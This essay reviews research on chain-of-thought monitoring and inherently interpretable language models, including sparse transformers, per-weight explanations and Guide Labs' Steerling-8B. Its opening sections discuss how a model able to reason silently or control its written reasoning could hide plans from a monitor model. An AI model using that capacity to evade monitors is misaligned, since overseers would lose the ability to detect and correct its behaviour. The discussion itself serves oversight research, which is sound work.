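Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is a ready-made explanation that looks the same whether the model is a transformer, a state-space model or a mixture of experts. But it is output rather than an internal part of the model, and it may leave out some of the computation that led to the answer.

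According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, watching for misbehaviour in this text can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, measures how well this works by having another language model, the monitor, read the reasoning. Its score is

g-mean² = (share of bad cases flagged) · (share of good cases cleared).

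A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases at random scores at most 0.25. As with the explainers that describe neurons, the score depends on the monitor as well as on the model it reads, so a comparison of two models should use the same monitor for both or, preferably, the same set of several monitors.

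OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how scale, architecture and training affect two indirect measures. The first is how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning. If it can work out a plan without writing it down, a monitor may find nothing in the text. The second is how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains, for example by following an instruction to leave something out. A model that can do this could also hide something from a monitor.

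The ability to reason silently improved as the perplexity of the base model, the model before any further training, went down. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens. Larger models trained on more text usually have lower perplexity. Some changes to the architecture also improved silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

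*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. The post reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without written reasoning, and calls on all leading AI companies to publish this relationship for their own models. It also discusses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before producing a token. This lets a model compute more without writing anything down, so two models with the same perplexity could still differ in how much they can do without written reasoning.

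There are good reasons to expect this trend, but neither measure shows that a monitor fails more often. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can leave something out may do so only when asked. OpenAI itself calls the measures imperfect. They indicate how much a model could keep out of its text, while g-mean² measures how much a monitor finds on a particular set of tests.

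A model can write clearly and still be hard to monitor. A larger model may organise its reasoning better than a smaller one but leave out the step that matters. People who rated only readability would then prefer the larger model, even though a monitor would learn less from it. Testing whether readers can predict the model's next action from its reasoning would expose the omission, as long as the tests include cases where readers could not predict the action from the task alone.

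## Models trained to be interpretable

Developers trained most of the models compared so far only to perform well, so any easily understood units or small circuits were a by-product. If training also rewards interpretability, larger models might use their extra capacity to become more interpretable.

One early attempt changed the activation function that neurons apply to their summed inputs. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues introduced the softmax linear unit, in which each neuron's output depends on the whole layer:

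output of neuron i = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

If three neurons have sums of 4, 1 and 1, their outputs are 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05. Weakly active neurons contribute almost nothing, so training favours features that have a neuron to themselves over features spread thinly across many. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's summary in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), this raised the share of neurons that respond to a single concept without making the model worse at predicting text. The result only concerns the neurons that became clearer, and the network may still store many other features across the rest.

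### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons instead. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in representing dozens of features. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A dense model here means one whose weights are almost all nonzero, so ordinary mixture-of-experts models count as dense.

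To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, a program searches for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15. If this is the usual cross-entropy, it corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer, since exp(−0.15) ≈ 0.86. The program learns which nodes it can delete and holds each deleted node at its average activation. The nodes are single neurons and channels, much smaller than the whole attention heads in most circuit studies, and an edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes.

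The final measure is the geometric mean of the number of edges over all tasks:

(n₁ · n₂ · … · n₂₀)^(1/20).

With a geometric mean, one very large circuit doesn't dominate the result. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary average is 505.

The sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges than those of a dense model with the same loss on its training data. Deleting only the circuits' nodes severely harmed the sparse model's performance, which showed that the circuits were necessary for the tasks.

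The factor of 16 probably overstates how much less a person has to learn, because the program deletes nodes, not individual weights. Suppose a circuit has ten neurons that each read from the same ten channels, and only 20 of these connections matter. The circuit would have 100 edges in a dense model, because even negligible weights are nonzero, but could have 20 in a sparse one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that removing edges directly would be better.

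Their close study of three circuits is more convincing than the count. The circuit for closing strings needs only 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second neuron's output to copy its type.

The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is good evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism.

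However, they chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Their account of the bracket circuit also leaves out 59 other components, which have 1,217 connections to the rest of the network.

Making a model of a given size sparser shrank its circuits but made it worse at predicting code. With the same number of nonzero weights, wider models had smaller circuits and predicted code better. This is probably because the connections were spread over more neurons, so each neuron had fewer. Optimists about scale had hoped for this result, but here it depends on limiting the number of nonzero weights, which ordinary training does not do.

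Nobody knows how far the trend continues. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, and the researchers do not expect the method to produce competitive models.

They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one, training the two together with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

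### Explaining single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether one short description can cover every situation in which a weight matters.

They set a single weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read these passages and wrote 100 short Python functions, each of them a guess at when the weight matters. One such function might be true whenever the token is 200, 201, 202 or a similar number. To test a function, the researchers switched the weight on only where the function is true, and then only where it is false. They calculated

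recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on where the function is true − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

The inverse uses the same formula, but with the weight on only where the function is false. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose the loss is 2.00 normally and 2.10 without the weight. If the loss is 2.02 with the weight on only where the function is true, the recovery is 0.8. If it is 2.08 with the weight on only where the function is false, the inverse is 0.2, so the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. The second condition excludes a function that is always true, which would otherwise qualify with a perfect score.

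The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The models include a sparse and a dense transformer from Drori (2026), which have the same architecture and were trained on simple stories. The last column counts only weights whose average score on ten new pieces of text was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Reliable on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
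| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the best comparison because the others also differ in training data. The sparse model's lead over the dense one grows from a factor of 1.6 in the first column to 6.4 in the last, so many of the descriptions for the dense model must have been accidental.

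Noise may explain part of the gap between the sparse and dense models, since each weight in a dense model has very little effect, which could make its score noisy and a reliable pass unlikely. But among the weights with a large effect, 20–30% passed in the sparse models and at most 3% in the dense ones, though the dense models had few such weights.

The result looks different in absolute numbers. About 2% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are nonzero, or roughly 20,000 per million. Of these, about 1,900 have a reliable description and 18,100 do not. Per million weights in the dense model, about 15,000 have a reliable description and 985,000 do not. The dense model has more explained weights, but an auditor would much prefer the sparse model's smaller number of unexplained ones.

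All four models are small, so the study cannot show how these rates change with scale. Describing when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases.

### A layer of named concepts

Researchers still have to find out what the parts of a sparse model mean. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs instead chose the meanings before training. The company built the language model Steerling-8B this way.

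A language model first tagged millions of passages, and the tags were then grouped into a library of 33,732 concepts, such as academic and commercial publishing. A second, smaller model used this library to label the training text.

Steerling-8B is a transformer with an additional concept module just before its final output step. The module splits the transformer's last activation vector h into three parts:

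h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a sum of vectors for the known concepts, each multiplied by how active that concept is. The second, u, is a similar sum over 101,196 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Because the output step is linear, the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions, so one can measure how much the publishing concept raised the score of "paperback".

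The sum is exact whatever the concepts mean, because ε is defined as the remainder. It explains only the final step, not how the transformer computed which concepts are active. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make every neuron or attention head understandable.

They use four measures of interpretability:

- Concept loss measures how well the module predicts the labels of new text.
- Independence loss measures how strongly k and u vary together, which they should not do if they hold different information.
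- Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from k and u, ignoring whether each contribution is positive or negative.
- Known concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its label.

The first two should be low and the last two high.

### Predicting Steerling-8B from smaller models

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a post from August, presents the main result as a law for how each measure m changes with training compute C:

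m(C) = e ± A · C^(−β).

Here e is the value that the measure approaches with unlimited compute, A is a constant, and β sets how quickly the measure approaches e. If β is 0.217, for example, ten times as much compute reduces the distance to e by 39%. All four measures improved with compute, both in models that predict the next token and in diffusion models, which can fill in masked tokens in any order within a block. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model.

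These fits used compute budgets from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31, although the post describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, almost 250 times the largest of those budgets, so predicting its scores was a demanding test of the fits.

The researchers also fitted a second law that treats the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D separately:

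m(P, D) = e ± (A₁ · P^(−α) + A₂ · D^(−β)).

It fitted the small models better. Concept loss and independence loss depended mainly on model size, and alignment mainly on the amount of data. The table gives β and e from the first law for the diffusion models, followed by the predictions of both laws and the actual values.

| Measure | β | e | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Steerling-8B |
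|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.054 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 0.217 | 0.000 | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.134 | 1.000 | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 0.349 | 3.920 | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

Three of the four predictions were close. Guide Labs reports that the model did better than predicted on the fourth, independence loss, but this is true only of the first law. The second law, which fitted the small models better, predicted 0.624, and the actual loss was about two and a half times as high. The loss rose further, to 2.863, when the researchers trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions.

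More training didn't always help within the main run either. Independence loss was low for most of the run but rose sharply in the final third. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and ended at 3.73. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise in independence loss to their training schedule. For the last 150 billion tokens, they changed how they penalised dependence, which brought the loss down from 1.907 to about 1.55. The problem had not appeared in the small models, so a smooth trend across small models is only a rough guide to how a large training run will turn out.

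### What the four measures leave open

The low concept loss of 0.002 is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given passage. In a test of the labelling program, passages had about eight labels each. If that is typical, a module that gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, regardless of the text would also have a loss of about 0.002. A module that used each concept's overall frequency instead would have an even lower loss. Without such a baseline, it is hard to tell from a loss of 0.002 how well the module recognises concepts.

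Independence loss is based on squared covariances, so it depends on the size of the numbers in k and u. Halving all these numbers would divide the loss by 16, although k and u would be just as dependent as before. If the numbers tend to be smaller in larger models, the loss could fall with scale even if k and u are no better separated.

Concept contribution counts unlabelled concepts as well as labelled ones. If labelled concepts (k) contribute 1 to a token's score, unlabelled concepts (u) contribute 8 and the remainder (ε) contributes 1, the measure is 0.9, although labelled concepts account for only a tenth of the total. Steerling-8B's score of 0.876 is therefore not the share of its predictions that people can read in terms of the library's labelled concepts.

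Training also optimises most of what the measures test. Concept loss and independence loss are themselves part of the training objective, and another part pushes the residual towards zero, which raises concept contribution. Alignment is the exception in the small models. For Steerling-8B, however, the researchers added short training phases that reward a concept for promoting words typical of it, which is close to what alignment measures. (Alignment rose only from 3.73 to 3.77 over that stage of training.)

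Finally, the library stays the same size as the model grows. The smallest model represents its concepts in 320 dimensions, and Steerling-8B uses 4,096. A fixed set of features interfere less with each other in a wider space, as in the toy models of superposition, and Guide Labs suggests a similar explanation. An ordinary language model may use the extra dimensions for additional features, so the trend may not hold there.

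### The cost to capability

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module adds a small overhead that does not grow with scale. They trained small models with and without it, and loss fell somewhat faster with compute in the models that had it. They attribute this difference to the fixed library, which is a heavy burden for small models, rather than to an advantage that would let models with the module eventually overtake ordinary ones. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

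The full-size model, Steerling-8B, averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size from other developers, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%, with scores ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. These results are compatible with the module slightly reducing performance, but the models also differ in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the module's effect.

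The small loss in capability is also less surprising than it sounds, because after training the three parts add up to the original vector, so the output step receives exactly what it would receive without the module. In an experiment with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers removed the residual so that everything had to pass through the concepts. Concept contribution rose to 1 by definition, but accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning fell from about 36% to 31%. The researchers kept the residual in their design, which therefore preserves capability partly by leaving some of the computation unexplained.

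### The case for Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B's designers mainly argue that explaining a model after training is unreliable. They cite Korznikov and colleagues' finding that partly random dictionaries can score about as well as normal ones. In Steerling-8B, by contrast, concepts are part of the calculation, so changing a concept's vector changes the output, and for the final step this effect can be worked out in advance.

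They also tested whether people understand the library. For each of 100 concepts, they listed words that are unusually common in text with that label. Nine people tried to name the lists, and found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and an incoherent one in 17%. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 and names written by people 3.50, while names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

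This is good evidence that the library's names make sense to people, at least for these concepts. But the word lists came from the labelled text, not from Steerling-8B, so the study cannot show that the model's internal concepts match their names.

Steering provides more direct evidence. The researchers added a concept's vector to the model's activations and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. After the additional training for steering, the model averaged 1.25 for how clearly the concept appeared and 1.06 for writing quality. An earlier version of the model scored 0.03 for the concept without steering. When the prompt named the concept, that version scored 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality. The vectors influence what the model writes, but the text is somewhat less fluent.

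Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) support the general idea in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models, and report that language models built on their theory match equivalent opaque ones. Their support is not entirely independent, since the Guide Labs team thanks Pietro Barbiero for feedback. Under their theory's stricter standard, a model has to share the user's concepts, base its output only on those concepts, and combine them in ways the user can follow. Steerling-8B does not fully meet the second condition, because its unlabelled concepts and its residual also affect the output. It is doubtful that it meets the third, since a single prediction can draw on up to 160 concepts.

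The four measures cannot show whether Steerling-8B is more interpretable than an ordinary model, because they score a concept module, which ordinary models lack. A fair comparison needs a test that applies to both, such as measuring how much an explanation helps people predict a model's answers. The small models trained with and without the module would suit this test because they share the same basic designs and training data. Repeating it at several sizes would show whether the module helps, and whether it helps more as models grow.
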